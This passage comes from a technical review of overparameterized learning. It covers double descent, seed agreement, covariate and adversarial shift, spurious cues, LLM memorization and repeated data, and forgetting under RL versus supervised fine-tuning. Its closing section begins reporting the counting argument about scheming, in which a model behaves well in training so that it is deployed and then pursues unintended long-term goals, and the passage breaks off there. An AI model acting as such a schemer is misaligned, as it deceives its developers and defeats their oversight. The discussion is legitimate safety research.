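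The widest convolutional networks had the highest agreement scores. Somepalli and colleagues repeated the double descent experiment of Nakkiran and colleagues to follow the effect of width through the interpolation threshold. They trained ResNet-18s of widths 1 to 64 with 20 percent of the labels wrong. Agreement between seeds was high for very narrow and very wide networks but broke down at a width of about 10, where test error peaked. At that width, the networks divided the planes into many small regions of different classes, and the regions changed from run to run. With correct labels, agreement also dipped near the threshold, but not enough to produce a peak in test error.

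They found a similar curve when they fixed the starting weights and varied the training sample. This fits the theory of Adlam and Pennington, in which the term that grows at the threshold is an interaction between the starting weights and the training sample. Such a term appears when either one varies and the other stays fixed.

### Errors that runs have in common

The same experiment shows how wide networks can agree on mistakes. All runs used the same wrong labels. At the threshold, a mislabeled training image lay just inside the boundary of a region of its wrong class, but at width 64 it lay near the middle of a larger region of that class. Test error still fell, which Somepalli and colleagues attribute to the unstable fragments disappearing, not to the regions around mislabeled images shrinking.

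Agreement can also come from the architecture. In one plane of images formed by blending photographs of an airplane, a frog and a bird, Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers consistently predicted "automobile" in a region where convolutional networks did not. Each type of network was fairly consistent across seeds, but the types differed from one another. Repeated runs of one architecture can therefore agree on a label that the data alone do not determine. The differences between architectures are not evidence that either answer is wrong, because a blend of three photographs has no correct label.

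For ordinary test images, we can work out how many errors two runs must share. Suppose each is wrong on a fraction e of images, they disagree on a fraction d, and both are wrong on a fraction c. Exactly one of them is wrong on 2(e − c) of the images, and they disagree on all of these. Therefore 2(e − c) is at most d, and

c ≥ e − d/2.

The fifty ImageNet networks of D'Amour and colleagues had an error of 24.1 percent, and a pair disagreed on 16 percent of images on average. In an average pair, both networks were therefore wrong on at least 16.1 percent of images, or two-thirds of each network's errors. They gave the same wrong label on at least 8.1 percent of images (24.1 minus 16), about a third of each network's errors. If training made the networks agree completely without changing their accuracy, they would share every error, and comparing runs would no longer reveal any errors.

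## What is fixed, and what is not, on inputs unlike the training data

The theorems on test error assume that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. If new inputs vary strongly in the directions that a model used to fit noise, the same model can make very large errors.

### Stored noise on new kinds of input

The earlier example had 1,000 training examples, ten large input directions and 100,000 small ones, each with variance 0.0001. The minimum-norm solution fit label noise of variance σ² with weights whose squared length was about 100σ². On a new input, these weights cause an average squared error of about 0.01σ², which is their squared length times the variance of each small direction.

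Now suppose the new inputs come from a noisier sensor and have a variance of 1 in the small directions. The error rises to about 100σ², although neither the model nor the correct answers have changed. If the noise variance σ² and the variance of the true signal are both 1, the trained model's error is about 100 times that of a model that always outputs zero.

Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*, derive a general formula. Covariate shift is a change in the inputs that leaves the correct answer for any given input the same. Suppose a shift multiplies the variance of the k large directions by α and that of the small ones by β. Up to constant factors, the error from label noise is then

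σ²(α · k/n + β · n/R),

where n is the number of training examples and R is the effective number of small directions. In the example, k/n and n/R are both 0.01 and β is 10,000, which again gives about 100σ². The formula requires that the training inputs meet the conditions for benign overfitting and that the shift rescales the directions without rotating them.

A shift can also reduce the error. If α is 2 and β is 0.1, whether the error falls depends on the number of small directions. With 10,000 of them (and the same total variance), n/R is 0.1 and the error falls from 0.11σ² to 0.03σ². With a million, n/R is 0.001 and the error rises from 0.011σ² to about 0.020σ², because most of the error then comes from the large directions.

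Mallinar and colleagues conclude that more overparameterization makes the solution more robust to shifts in the small directions, since n/R shrinks as R grows. More overparameterization does not protect against shifts in the large directions. Even for the small directions, the conclusion depends on how we measure the shift. In the next table, the small directions always have a total variance of 10 in training.

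| Small directions | Noise error, no shift | Noise error, each variance times 10,000 | Noise error, each variance raised to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1σ² | 1,000σ² | 100σ² |
| 100,000 | 0.01σ² | 100σ² | 100σ² |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001σ² | 10σ² | 100σ² |

The last column is constant because the stored noise has the same squared length in every row. Extra directions help when variance rises by a given factor, but not when it rises to a given level.

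Mallinar and colleagues tested their predictions with minimum-norm linear classifiers on CIFAR-10 photographs. Blurring the test images, which lowers their variance, raised accuracy above its level on the original images. Adding pixel noise, which raises the variance of the low-variance directions, reduced accuracy. Results for three-layer ReLU networks trained on synthetic data matched the linear theory when the inputs had more dimensions than there were training examples. When the inputs had fewer dimensions, even shifts that the theory predicted would help increased the error, and the same happened with ResNets on CIFAR-10. The width of the synthetic-data networks made no difference in either case, so the benefit the theory predicts from added input dimensions doesn't extend to added width.

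### When extra width does help

Two analyses of random-feature models find a benefit from width. In *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021) study Gaussian inputs with noisy linear labels. They prove that the error on shifted inputs does not rise as the model gains parameters past the interpolation threshold. However, the bias can behave irregularly if the shift changes the overall scale of the inputs.

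For models without a penalty, Tripuraneni and colleagues also find an exact linear relationship between the errors on shifted and unshifted inputs as the number of excess parameters varies. Experiments on real images show a similar trend. They cite Recht and colleagues, who found that classifiers that gain one percentage point of accuracy on CIFAR-10 tend to gain about 1.7 points on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set with a natural shift.

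Hao, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *On the Benefits of Over-parameterization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, add a random displacement to each test input, comparable in size to the input. Under conditions for benign overfitting, the excess error on ordinary inputs goes to zero as the data grow, but on displaced inputs it stays at a constant level. Adding random features reduces the error on displaced inputs, because it makes the stored parts of different training examples more nearly perpendicular. Averaging several models with independent starting weights also reduces this error.

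Both results exclude the most dangerous kinds of shift. Tripuraneni and colleagues draw the true weights at random with no preferred direction, so no part of the input is a misleading cue for the label. Hao and colleagues require the displacement to be independent of both the original input and the label noise. Their example is a model that predicts men's body weight from their height and is then applied to men from a country where people are taller. The inputs shift, but the relationship between height and body weight is the same in both countries.

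### Changes aimed at the model

An adversary can choose the change to the input that does the most damage. In the spiked example, the stored noise forms a weight vector of length 10σ, so moving an input by 0.3 along this vector changes the prediction by 3σ. This move is only about a fifteenth of the input's typical length and does not affect the correct answer. A move of the same length in a random small direction typically changes the prediction by about 0.01σ.

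Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, prove that the minimum-norm solution is always vulnerable in this way when overfitting is benign, even if the true function is robust. The example suggests why. The stored noise has a squared length of about nσ²/S, where S is the total variance of the small directions. Benign overfitting requires S to be small compared to n, which makes this length large, and an adversary can exploit all of it. As the dataset grows, the ordinary excess error goes to zero while the adversarial error grows without limit. Hao and Zhang also show that, under suitable conditions, no single ridge penalty makes both errors small.

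*How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) reports a similar pattern on a simplified version of MNIST. As models fit more label noise, adversarial error rose far faster than test error, and early stopping helped.

This weakness can also arise without wrong labels. In Ranade and Sahai's model, where every label is correct, a predictor built from the training inputs also picks up their irrelevant parts. This residue barely affects predictions on random test inputs, but an adversary can change an input in a way that lines up with it. The predictor therefore needs fewer examples to reach low test error than to reach low adversarial sensitivity.

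Whether fitting noise leaves a model open to attack also depends on how engineers train the model. Adversarial training defends a model by training it on inputs altered to fool it. In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, Chen, Cao and Gu (2021) prove that linear classifiers trained this way can fit noisy labels and still come close to the lowest possible ordinary and adversarial error, provided that the alterations are moderate.

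### Larger models and misleading cues

A cue can predict the label for most of the training data and fail for a minority. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied two image collections with such a cue. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the label was whether the person had blond hair and the cue was gender, because few of the blond people were men. In Waterbirds, the label was whether the bird was a waterbird or a landbird and the cue was the background, because most waterbirds appeared against water. The researchers split each collection into four groups by label and cue and recorded the error on the worst group. In training, they gave more weight to examples from small groups so that all four groups counted equally.

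| | Smaller model: worst-group training error | Smaller model: worst-group test error | Models with zero training error: worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ResNet-10 | 12.4% | 25.6% | Over 60% |
| Waterbirds, random features | 17.7% | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |

In both cases, average test error fell as the models got larger. On CelebA, the largest models were less accurate on blond men than guessing would be, though they fit every blond man in the training set.

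To find the cause, Sagawa and colleagues built an artificial dataset of 3,000 training examples in which a cue matched the label 90 percent of the time. Each input had 100 very noisy features that depended on the label and 100 much cleaner ones that depended on the cue. Adding up the label's features gives the right answer for about 84 percent of examples, so a model that uses only these features must memorize the other 480 or so. The cue's features identify the cue almost perfectly, so a model that uses only those must memorize just the 300 examples where the cue doesn't match the label.

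An overparameterized model memorizes an example much as it stores label noise, and each memorized example adds about the same amount to the squared length of the weight vector. The solution with the shortest weight vector therefore tends to memorize the fewest examples, and here that solution follows the cue. A small model cannot memorize the exceptions, and because they count for more in training, it has to find a rule that works for them too. On the artificial data, an underparameterized model had the lowest worst-group error, 28.5 percent, while the error of very large models leveled off at about 55 percent.

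This explanation predicts that increasing model size should no longer do harm if following the cue requires more memorization. With equal groups, following the cue would leave 1,500 exceptions to memorize, and the large models had the lowest worst-group error. Sagawa and colleagues got the same reversal on the image collections by discarding examples until every group was the size of the smallest. An overparameterized network trained on 3.4 percent of CelebA had a worst-group error of 15.1 percent and an average error of 11.1 percent. The small network trained on all the data had a worst-group error of 25.6 percent and an average error of 11.3 percent.

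They also prove a version of the result for a linear classifier with many noise features. The classifier approaches the maximum-margin solution, which doesn't depend on how much weight each group gets in training. If the exceptions make up at most one in 2,001 examples and the cue is precise enough, the classifier's worst-group error is at least two-thirds, while a model without the noise features can stay below one quarter. The maximum-margin solution is unique for a given dataset, so every run that reaches it follows the cue. Extra capacity therefore settles the model's behavior in this case, but on the wrong rule. The image experiments measured error by group, not agreement between runs, so it is still an inference that the same holds for networks.

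The harm from size also depends on the extra weight given to small groups. Without that weight, Sagawa and colleagues found high worst-group error at every model size. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, analyze this more common kind of training, which weights all examples equally. They divide each input into a core part that determines the label, such as a boat, and a part that is only correlated with the label, such as the water behind the boat. They measure reliance on the background by replacing the boat with an unrelated object and checking whether the prediction still tracks the original label.

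They find that linear regression with more examples than weights and no penalty does not rely on the background on average, but that a ridge penalty introduces such reliance. For example, suppose the label equals a core feature x, and a cue has a correlation of 0.9 with x, where x and the cue both have variance 1. Without a penalty, the weights on x and the cue are 1 and 0. With plenty of data and a penalty of 0.1 times the squared length of the weights, they become about 0.73 and 0.23, because splitting the weight between the two features reduces the squared length. The model then predicts 95 percent of the correct value when the cue equals x, but only half when the cue equals −x. As the penalty grows, reliance on the cue rises and then falls, because a very strong penalty shrinks both weights toward zero.

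The penalty that minimizes ordinary test error lies in the range where reliance on the cue is still rising. This makes sense because the cue is informative as long as the test data resemble the training data. An engineer who tunes the penalty on ordinary test data will therefore choose one that makes the model use the cue.

A very wide random-feature model behaves like linear regression with a ridge penalty, even if its designers set none. Bombari and Mondelli calculate that part of this effective penalty stays the same however wide the model gets. The size of that part depends on the activation function, the nonlinear function that each unit applies. In their example with 800 input entries and 2,000 training examples, it was about 0.05 for one common activation function, and the model relied on the cue. It was about 0.005 for a nearly linear function, and the model hardly relied on the cue.

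The proof covers individual predictions, including those on inputs from a different distribution. The equivalent ridge regression does not contain the random features, so two sufficiently wide models with different seeds give almost the same answer and use the cue to the same degree. The theorem requires the width to grow faster than the number of examples. In experiments, overparameterized two-layer ReLU networks also kept using the cue with little or no penalty.

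### Equal test accuracy, different behavior elsewhere

In other cases, training does not determine a single rule, right or wrong. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with about the same test error. Their simplest example is a standard epidemic model with two parameters, the rate β at which the disease spreads and the number of days D that people stay infectious. Early in an epidemic, case counts grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so the data determine only this difference.

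Suppose the observed rate is 0.3 per day. Both β = 1.3 with D = 1 and β = 0.4 with D = 10 fit that rate. The first fit predicts that about 3 percent of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts about 40 percent. The starting guess for D determines which fit the optimizer returns. A model with two parameters can therefore be as underspecified as a large network if its solutions fit the data equally well.

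D'Amour and colleagues also studied a random-feature model whose width was proportional to the number of examples. For any set of random features, they could construct a small shift that tripled the model's error but barely affected a model with a different seed, even though the two models had the same test error. The agreement that Bombari and Mondelli prove does not rule this out, because it applies to much wider models and to inputs chosen without reference to the random features.

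To look for the same effect in practice, D'Amour and colleagues tested their fifty ResNet-50 networks on corrupted versions of the ImageNet test photographs. They also tested thirty versions of BiT, a larger image network that others had trained on 300 million images. They fine-tuned each version on ImageNet from the same pretrained weights, varying the seed and how they drew the starting values for fine-tuning. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in parentheses.

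| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Original ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |

The larger model was far more accurate on every corruption, but its runs still differed much more on most corruptions than on the original images. A run's accuracy on the original images poorly predicted its accuracy on the corrupted ones, so engineers could not have used it to pick the most robust run.

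The pattern also appeared in medicine. Ten networks for detecting eye disease, differing only in their fine-tuning seed, performed similarly on images from familiar cameras but varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. For skin conditions, accuracy on one skin type varied between runs by more than chance would easily explain, though that analysis was exploratory.

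D'Amour and colleagues pretrained the language model BERT, with 340 million parameters, from five random seeds and fine-tuned each of the five models twenty times per task. One task was to rate how similar two sentences are. For each profession, they measured how much more similar a model rated sentences about that profession to sentences about a woman than to sentences about a man. They then correlated this gap with the share of women in the profession. The correlation ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7 across runs and was largely unrelated to test accuracy. Some of the variation came from the pretraining seed, so fine-tuning did not remove all the differences between the pretrained models.

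Later studies confirm that random seeds matter, though they often measure the effect on ordinary tests. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) fine-tuned language models with five seeds on standard benchmarks. On COPA, a test of causal reasoning, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 3.6 percentage points (a variance of 12.8). *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds variation between seeds to a statistical test of whether one medical imaging model outperforms another. Its simulations show that claiming superiority requires stronger evidence when this variation is included.

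### Open behavior and fixed mistakes

D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with structural failure, in which the training data favor the wrong rule and identically trained models should all show the same defect. Retraining with new seeds helps distinguish the two, but models can also share a mistake because of the method's inductive bias. The next table sorts the main cases by what changes when a model is retrained on the same data with a new seed.

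| Behavior on unusual inputs | Effect of a new seed | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Errors from stored noise in a linear model started at zero | None | Fixed, unintended |
| Use of a cue by a maximum-margin linear classifier | None | Fixed, unintended |
| Use of a cue by a very wide random-feature model | Almost none | Fixed, unintended |
| Weak spot of a random-feature model of moderate width | A different weak spot | Open |
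| ResNet-50's accuracy on pixelated photographs | Varies by a few points | Open |
| BERT's association of professions with gender | Strength varies, but the correlation was positive in every run | Partly fixed, partly open |

As the last row shows, training can fix one aspect of a behavior and leave another open. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes an example, a 35-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to reason in Greek. Across three seeds, the model always reasoned in Greek and at about the same length, 132 to 152 words. But its benchmark scores varied more between seeds than between any of the training data or methods the researchers compared.

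We can estimate both parts for the image networks on the ObjectNet pictures. As on ordinary test images, the share of pictures on which two runs give the same wrong label is at least the average error minus the average disagreement.

| ObjectNet | Average error | Average disagreement between two runs | Same wrong label, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 74.1% | 50.9% | 23.2% |
| BiT | 48.0% | 25.3% | 22.7% |

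BiT's runs disagree half as often as the other model's, partly because they all start from the same pretrained weights. Yet the guaranteed minimum share of identical mistakes is almost the same for both models, and it makes up nearly half of BiT's errors.

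## How far the theory applies to large language models

Most of the theory so far concerns models that fit their training data exactly, and large language models come close to that in only some stages of training. Pretraining, the first stage, uses by far the most data. The network learns to predict the next token (a word or word fragment) in text collected mostly from the web. Fine-tuning then adapts the pretrained model using far fewer examples.

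### One pass over the text

The pretraining loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the token that comes next. Even an ideal model cannot reach zero loss on new text, because the preceding words rarely determine the next one. A model could reach zero loss on its training text by memorizing it, but much pretraining has used each passage only once. The model is then scored on each passage before training on it, so the training loss is in effect a test loss.

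Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, explain the formula that engineers commonly use for such runs, known as the Chinchilla law:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that comes from the unpredictability of language. The second term is the cost of a model too small to represent all the patterns in the text, and the third is the cost of too little text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, give the Chinchilla value of α as 0.34, so doubling the parameters cuts the second term by about 21 percent.

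This formula doesn't produce a peak, and published scaling curves for language models generally don't have one. The gains from size can also be explained without a theory of interpolation. A larger model has less bias, as in the classical account of models that are still too small for their data.

That does not mean the data settle everything the model does, as the differences between the BERT runs of D'Amour and colleagues show.

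### How many bits a model can memorize

We need to know how much text a model could memorize to tell how far pretraining is from an exact fit. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this in *How much do language models memorize?* using random data, which has no general patterns to learn. They trained small GPT-style models, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on sequences of 64 tokens, with each token drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each token carries 11 bits of information, so a sequence contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits. A model's loss on a sequence determines how many bits it takes to encode the sequence using the model, and the amount memorized is 704 bits minus that number.

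As the datasets grew, the amount memorized rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, so a model with a million parameters can store about 5,100 of these sequences. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the test on another family of Transformers and also found that capacity grows in proportion to size, but at only about 0.78 bits per parameter.

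Even the higher figure is small compared to the text used in pretraining. The usual Chinchilla recipe uses about 20 tokens per parameter. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) reports a fit to one web corpus in which the unpredictable part of the loss was about 3.4 bits per token. That is about 68 bits of unpredictable text per parameter, roughly 19 times what a parameter can store. For a model that Morris and colleagues mention, with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the same rough calculation gives a ratio of nearly 1,800. Such a model may still memorize some passages, especially ones that occur many times, but it cannot interpolate its training data.

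Morris and colleagues found double descent in smaller experiments, on both random sequences and real text. They kept the model fixed and added data. Test loss rose as the dataset approached the model's capacity and fell rapidly once the dataset exceeded it. They suggest that a model that can no longer store each example separately has to share information between examples, which leads it to generalize.

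The curve supports the idea that the peak occurs where a model can only just fit its data. But the second descent here happens because the dataset becomes too large for the model to fit exactly, so the curve is not evidence that a language model improves when it has more capacity than an exact fit requires.

### Bounds that do not require an exact fit

Some older theory covers language models whether or not they interpolate. Wilson describes a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training data:

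test loss ≤ training loss + Δ √((K log 2 + log(1/δ)) / 2n).

Here n is the number of independent training examples, Δ is the range of possible losses, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the trained model, given its architecture. Nobody can compute K exactly, but the size of a compressed file containing the model gives an upper limit. The bound depends on the function that training found, not on how many others the network could represent, so a model with billions of parameters can have a useful bound if it compresses well.

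The simple version does not apply directly to language models, because their tokens are not independent and their loss, −log p, has no upper limit. Wilson cites Finzi and colleagues (2025), among others, for versions that handle both problems, and describes this approach as consistent with the Chinchilla law.

In the simple formula, at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, the bound on the gap between training and test loss tightens with scale only if larger models need fewer bits per parameter. Suppose we count every token as an independent example, use 20 tokens per parameter, and can compress the model to 4 bits per parameter. Then K/n is 0.2 at every size, and for large n the formula's last term stays at about 0.26Δ. If larger models compress to 1 bit per parameter, that term falls to 0.13Δ.

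These bounds put an upper limit on a model's average loss on new text from the same source. They do not cover other kinds of text, whether different runs agree, or whether the model behaves as its designers want.

### When the text runs out

According to Kim and colleagues, the supply of web text grows by about 3 percent a year, while the computation spent on pretraining quadruples each year. Developers can use the extra computation by training on the same text repeatedly, which brings pretraining closer to the setting of the earlier theory.

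*Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022), by Hernandez and colleagues, was an early study of how repeated training data affects language models. Repeating only 10 percent of the data could do considerable harm, especially around the point where models began to memorize the repeated part. When 90 percent of the data was repeated, between 100 and 10,000 times, the test loss fell, rose and fell again during training.

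Chudnovsky and colleagues revisited the question using models with 34 to 344 million parameters. In each run, 90 percent of the tokens were fresh and 10 percent came from a small pool of repeated documents. They varied the size of the pool and the number of repeats while keeping the total number of tokens the same.

| Parameters | Most harmful number of repeats | Tokens in the pool | Computation wasted in the worst case |
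|---|---|---|---|
| 34 million | About 1,400 | 50,000 | 19% |
| 344 million | About 155 | 4.5 million | 33% |

The last column shows, for example, that the larger model did no better than one trained without repeats using 67 percent of the computation. Very small and very large pools did less damage. If the larger model can store 3.6 bits per parameter, the pool that harmed it most would fill only about 1 percent of its capacity, so the damage peaks at a pool size far too small to fill the model's memory.

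Chudnovsky and colleagues obtained a similar peak from linear regression with duplicated examples, where the model is given only some of the features that determine the label. The missing features act like label noise, as in the models of Hastie and colleagues, so fitting the duplicates means fitting noise specific to those examples.

Kim and colleagues restricted the whole training set to 200 million tokens. By the rough count above, that is about 0.7 billion bits, while their largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, could store about 5 billion. With standard weight decay, test loss rose when they used too many passes or too many parameters. Even when they tuned the number of passes for each model size, the model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

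This changed when they also tuned the weight decay. The largest models needed more than 30 times the usual amount, and the loss then fell steadily as models grew. The result matches the theory of ridge regression with a tuned penalty. It also means that the implicit regularization in ordinary training was not enough to make extra capacity harmless here.

Kim and colleagues then trained several models that differed only in their random seed and averaged their outputs. Three of the values below are extrapolations to infinitely large models or to an infinite number of models.

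| Training on 200 million tokens | Test loss |
|---|---|
| Best model with standard weight decay | 3.75 |
| One model of unlimited size, tuned weight decay | 3.43 |
| Unlimited number of 300-million-parameter models, averaged | 3.27 |
| Unlimited number of models of unlimited size, averaged | 3.17 |

Averaging helps only if the models make different predictions, so if the extrapolation from four model sizes is right, separate runs would still disagree however large the models became. By contrast, Vyas and colleagues found that with a single pass over the data, one wide network beat a large ensemble of narrow ones. Extra capacity seems to make separate runs agree more reliably when the models keep training on new data.

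Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of models, with up to 1 billion parameters and 16 passes through the data, to measure the cost of repetition. In their simplest formula, the Chinchilla law gains an extra term,

P · R · N/U,

where U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and P measures how readily the training method overfits. Doubling the model doubles this penalty, while the benefit of size shrinks, so for any fixed number of repeats there is a best size and no second descent beyond it. Raising the weight decay from 0.1 to 1 cut P by about 70 percent.

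Larger models overfit faster with each pass over the data, but they need fewer passes. For 500 million tokens and a fixed computing budget, a more detailed version of the formula gave 2.2 billion parameters and 3 passes. The Chinchilla law, which counts repeated text as new, gave 700 million parameters and 10 passes. The larger model reached a lower perplexity (the exponential of the loss), 17.7 against 20.4. As with early stopping in image networks, a large model can do well if training ends before it memorizes the data.

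Other ways of limiting memorization also help. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) added a training task that randomly masks parts of the input. This worked better than strong weight decay alone in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that training on repeated data works best with smaller batches than usual, probably because the extra gradient noise acts as implicit regularization.

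### Fine-tuning as a small change to a trained model

Fine-tuning typically uses few examples relative to the number of parameters, so the result depends on the starting point, as it does in linear models. That starting point is a pretrained model, and most of the fine-tuned model's knowledge is retained from it.

There are two main methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers that someone else has written or generated. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and training makes the ones that score well more likely. For mathematics and programming, a computer can often score answers by checking whether they are correct.

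Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, tested whether the linear theory describes either method. They took published models and replaced each with its linear approximation around the model it was trained from, the approximation that holds in lazy training. They measured the difference between each model and its approximation with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. KL(p‖q) is the average of log(p/q) over outputs drawn from p, and is zero if the two distributions are the same.

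For two models trained from Qwen3-8B-Base, the divergence was 0.04 after reinforcement learning and 17.9 after supervised fine-tuning. For three other models trained by reinforcement learning, it ranged from 0.05 to 0.13. By this measure, only reinforcement learning looked lazy. But these were published models with different training data, so the training method may not explain the whole difference. Earlier studies had also found nearly lazy training in supervised fine-tuning. The approximation also began to break down when Nguyen and colleagues continued reinforcement learning for a long time on hard problems.

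### The closest model that earns the reward

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning stays close to its starting point in a more specific sense. Suppose a model gives one of three answers to a question, two of which are correct.

| | Start | After reinforcement learning | After imitating examples of answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A (wrong) | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
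| Answer B (correct) | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Answer C (correct) | 0.1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| KL divergence from the start | 0 | 0.92 | 2.30 |

Both trained models are always right. Reinforcement learning removes the wrong answer and scales up the others in proportion, because it only reinforces answers that the model already gives. To see that no other solution is closer, let q be any distribution over the correct answers. Then

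KL(q‖start) = KL(q‖rescaled start) + log(1/0.4),

which is smallest when q is the rescaled start. Shenfeld and colleagues prove a general version for rewards of 0 or 1, under some conditions on the set of models that training can reach. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves a similar result for training with a penalty of strength β. In this simple case, the share of correct answers R becomes R/(R + (1 − R)e^(−1/β)). With β = 0.5 it rises from 0.4 to 0.83, and answer B remains three times as likely as answer C.

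A reward that only checks correctness gives the same score to every way of reaching a correct answer. Pretraining therefore determines how often the model uses each one, and if two pretraining runs differ in this, the difference would remain after training with that reward.

Shenfeld and colleagues compared how much reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning cause forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a model is trained on a new task. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, chemistry and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. At similar performance on the new task, models trained with reinforcement learning kept their old abilities nearly intact, while those trained with supervised fine-tuning lost much more.

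An experiment with a small network tested why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The network had learned to recognize clothing and to tell even digits from odd ones. It was then trained further on the digits alone, with any even digit accepted as a correct label for an even one. The KL divergence between its predictions before and after this training, measured on the new task, predicted how much it forgot about clothing with an R² of 0.96 (1 would be a perfect fit). Measures of how far the weights had moved reached at most 0.58. In the language models, the R² for the KL divergence was 0.71. Supervised fine-tuning on the correct labels closest to the network's own predictions caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so forgetting depended on which solution the network learned, not on the algorithm itself.

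The theorem concerns KL(trained‖start), but the best predictor in these results was KL(start‖trained). KL(trained‖start) came second, with an R² of 0.93. In the example, KL(start‖trained) is infinite for both trained models because they never give answer A.

### Replies and limits

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, argue that supervised fine-tuning doesn't have to make a model forget so much of what it could already do. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on three tasks, varying the step size and batch size. On the chemistry task, choosing these settings by new-task performance alone gained 2.2 percentage points more on the new task than choosing them for old and new abilities together, but lost 7.1 points on old abilities. Smaller steps and batches often prevented this forgetting.

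The experiments mainly compared supervised fine-tuning with a method that trains on the model's own answers but is not reinforcement learning. With good settings, the two were about equal on chemistry and tool use, though on bar exam questions supervised fine-tuning gained less and forgot more. In one comparison, *Retaining by Doing* (2025) had found more forgetting after supervised fine-tuning than after reinforcement learning. When that comparison was rerun with different settings, supervised fine-tuning matched the gain from reinforcement learning and forgot almost nothing. A preference for nearby solutions can therefore come from small steps as well as from training on a model's own answers. Doubling the model's size to 14 billion parameters did not remove the problem.

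How far training shifts a model's outputs may not by itself explain how much the model forgets. In a small experiment, *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) compared two training methods that shifted a model's outputs by almost exactly the same distance, on a measure other than KL divergence. One model kept 83 percent of its old performance and the other kept 95 percent.

In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that models trained with reinforcement learning also forget when they learn several unfamiliar tasks in a row. They trained vision-language models on five recent sets of problems, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. Penalizing KL divergence from the earlier model, measured on the new task, did not prevent the forgetting.

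Luo and colleagues explain this with a bound that uses the divergence on the old task. If scores range from 0 to 1 and answers have at most H tokens, the average score on the old task changes by at most

√(H · KL / 2),

where KL is the average divergence per token on old questions. For 100-token answers and a divergence of 0.0002, the score can drop by at most 0.1. The divergence on new questions gives no such guarantee unless the two tasks are similar. A fine-tuned model can therefore stay close to its starting point on the questions used in training and still change substantially on others.

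## How the results are used in the dispute over scheming

A schemer would do well on its training tasks and later pursue a goal its designers never intended. It would fit the training data as well as a model with the intended goal. Both sides in the dispute over scheming therefore cite research on which model training produces when several fit the data equally well, but they draw opposite conclusions from it.

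### The counting argument

Carlsmith's report presents the counting argument in a strict and a hazy form. The strict form has four steps:

1. Models that do not scheme need fairly specific goals to earn high reward in training.
2. Schemers can earn high reward with a very wide range of goals, as long as the goals concern what happens after the period that training scores.
3. So more of the possible high-reward models are schemers.
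4. So, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

The second step holds because a schemer with almost any long-term goal has a reason to behave well for now, so that its developers deploy it unchanged. This assumes that scheming would work as a strategy and that the model understands its situation well enough to see that it would.

The hazy form concludes only that scheming deserves substantial probability unless we have reason to think that training selects against it, because there are many ways a model could become a schemer and still earn high reward. Carlsmith finds this form more convincing, though he concedes that it is "not especially principled", as *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* notes. He also thinks that some version of the counting argument underlies most other arguments for expecting schemers.

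Both forms need a link between how many models are of a given kind and how likely training is to produce one.

### Double descent as a reason for worry

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger had already used double descent to argue that the inductive bias of training matters more as models grow. In *Understanding "Deep Double Descent"* (2019), he argues that there is almost only one way to fit the training data at the interpolation threshold, but many ways past it, where SGD's inductive bias determines which one it finds. Training error is zero in both cases, so he attributes the fall in test error to this bias.

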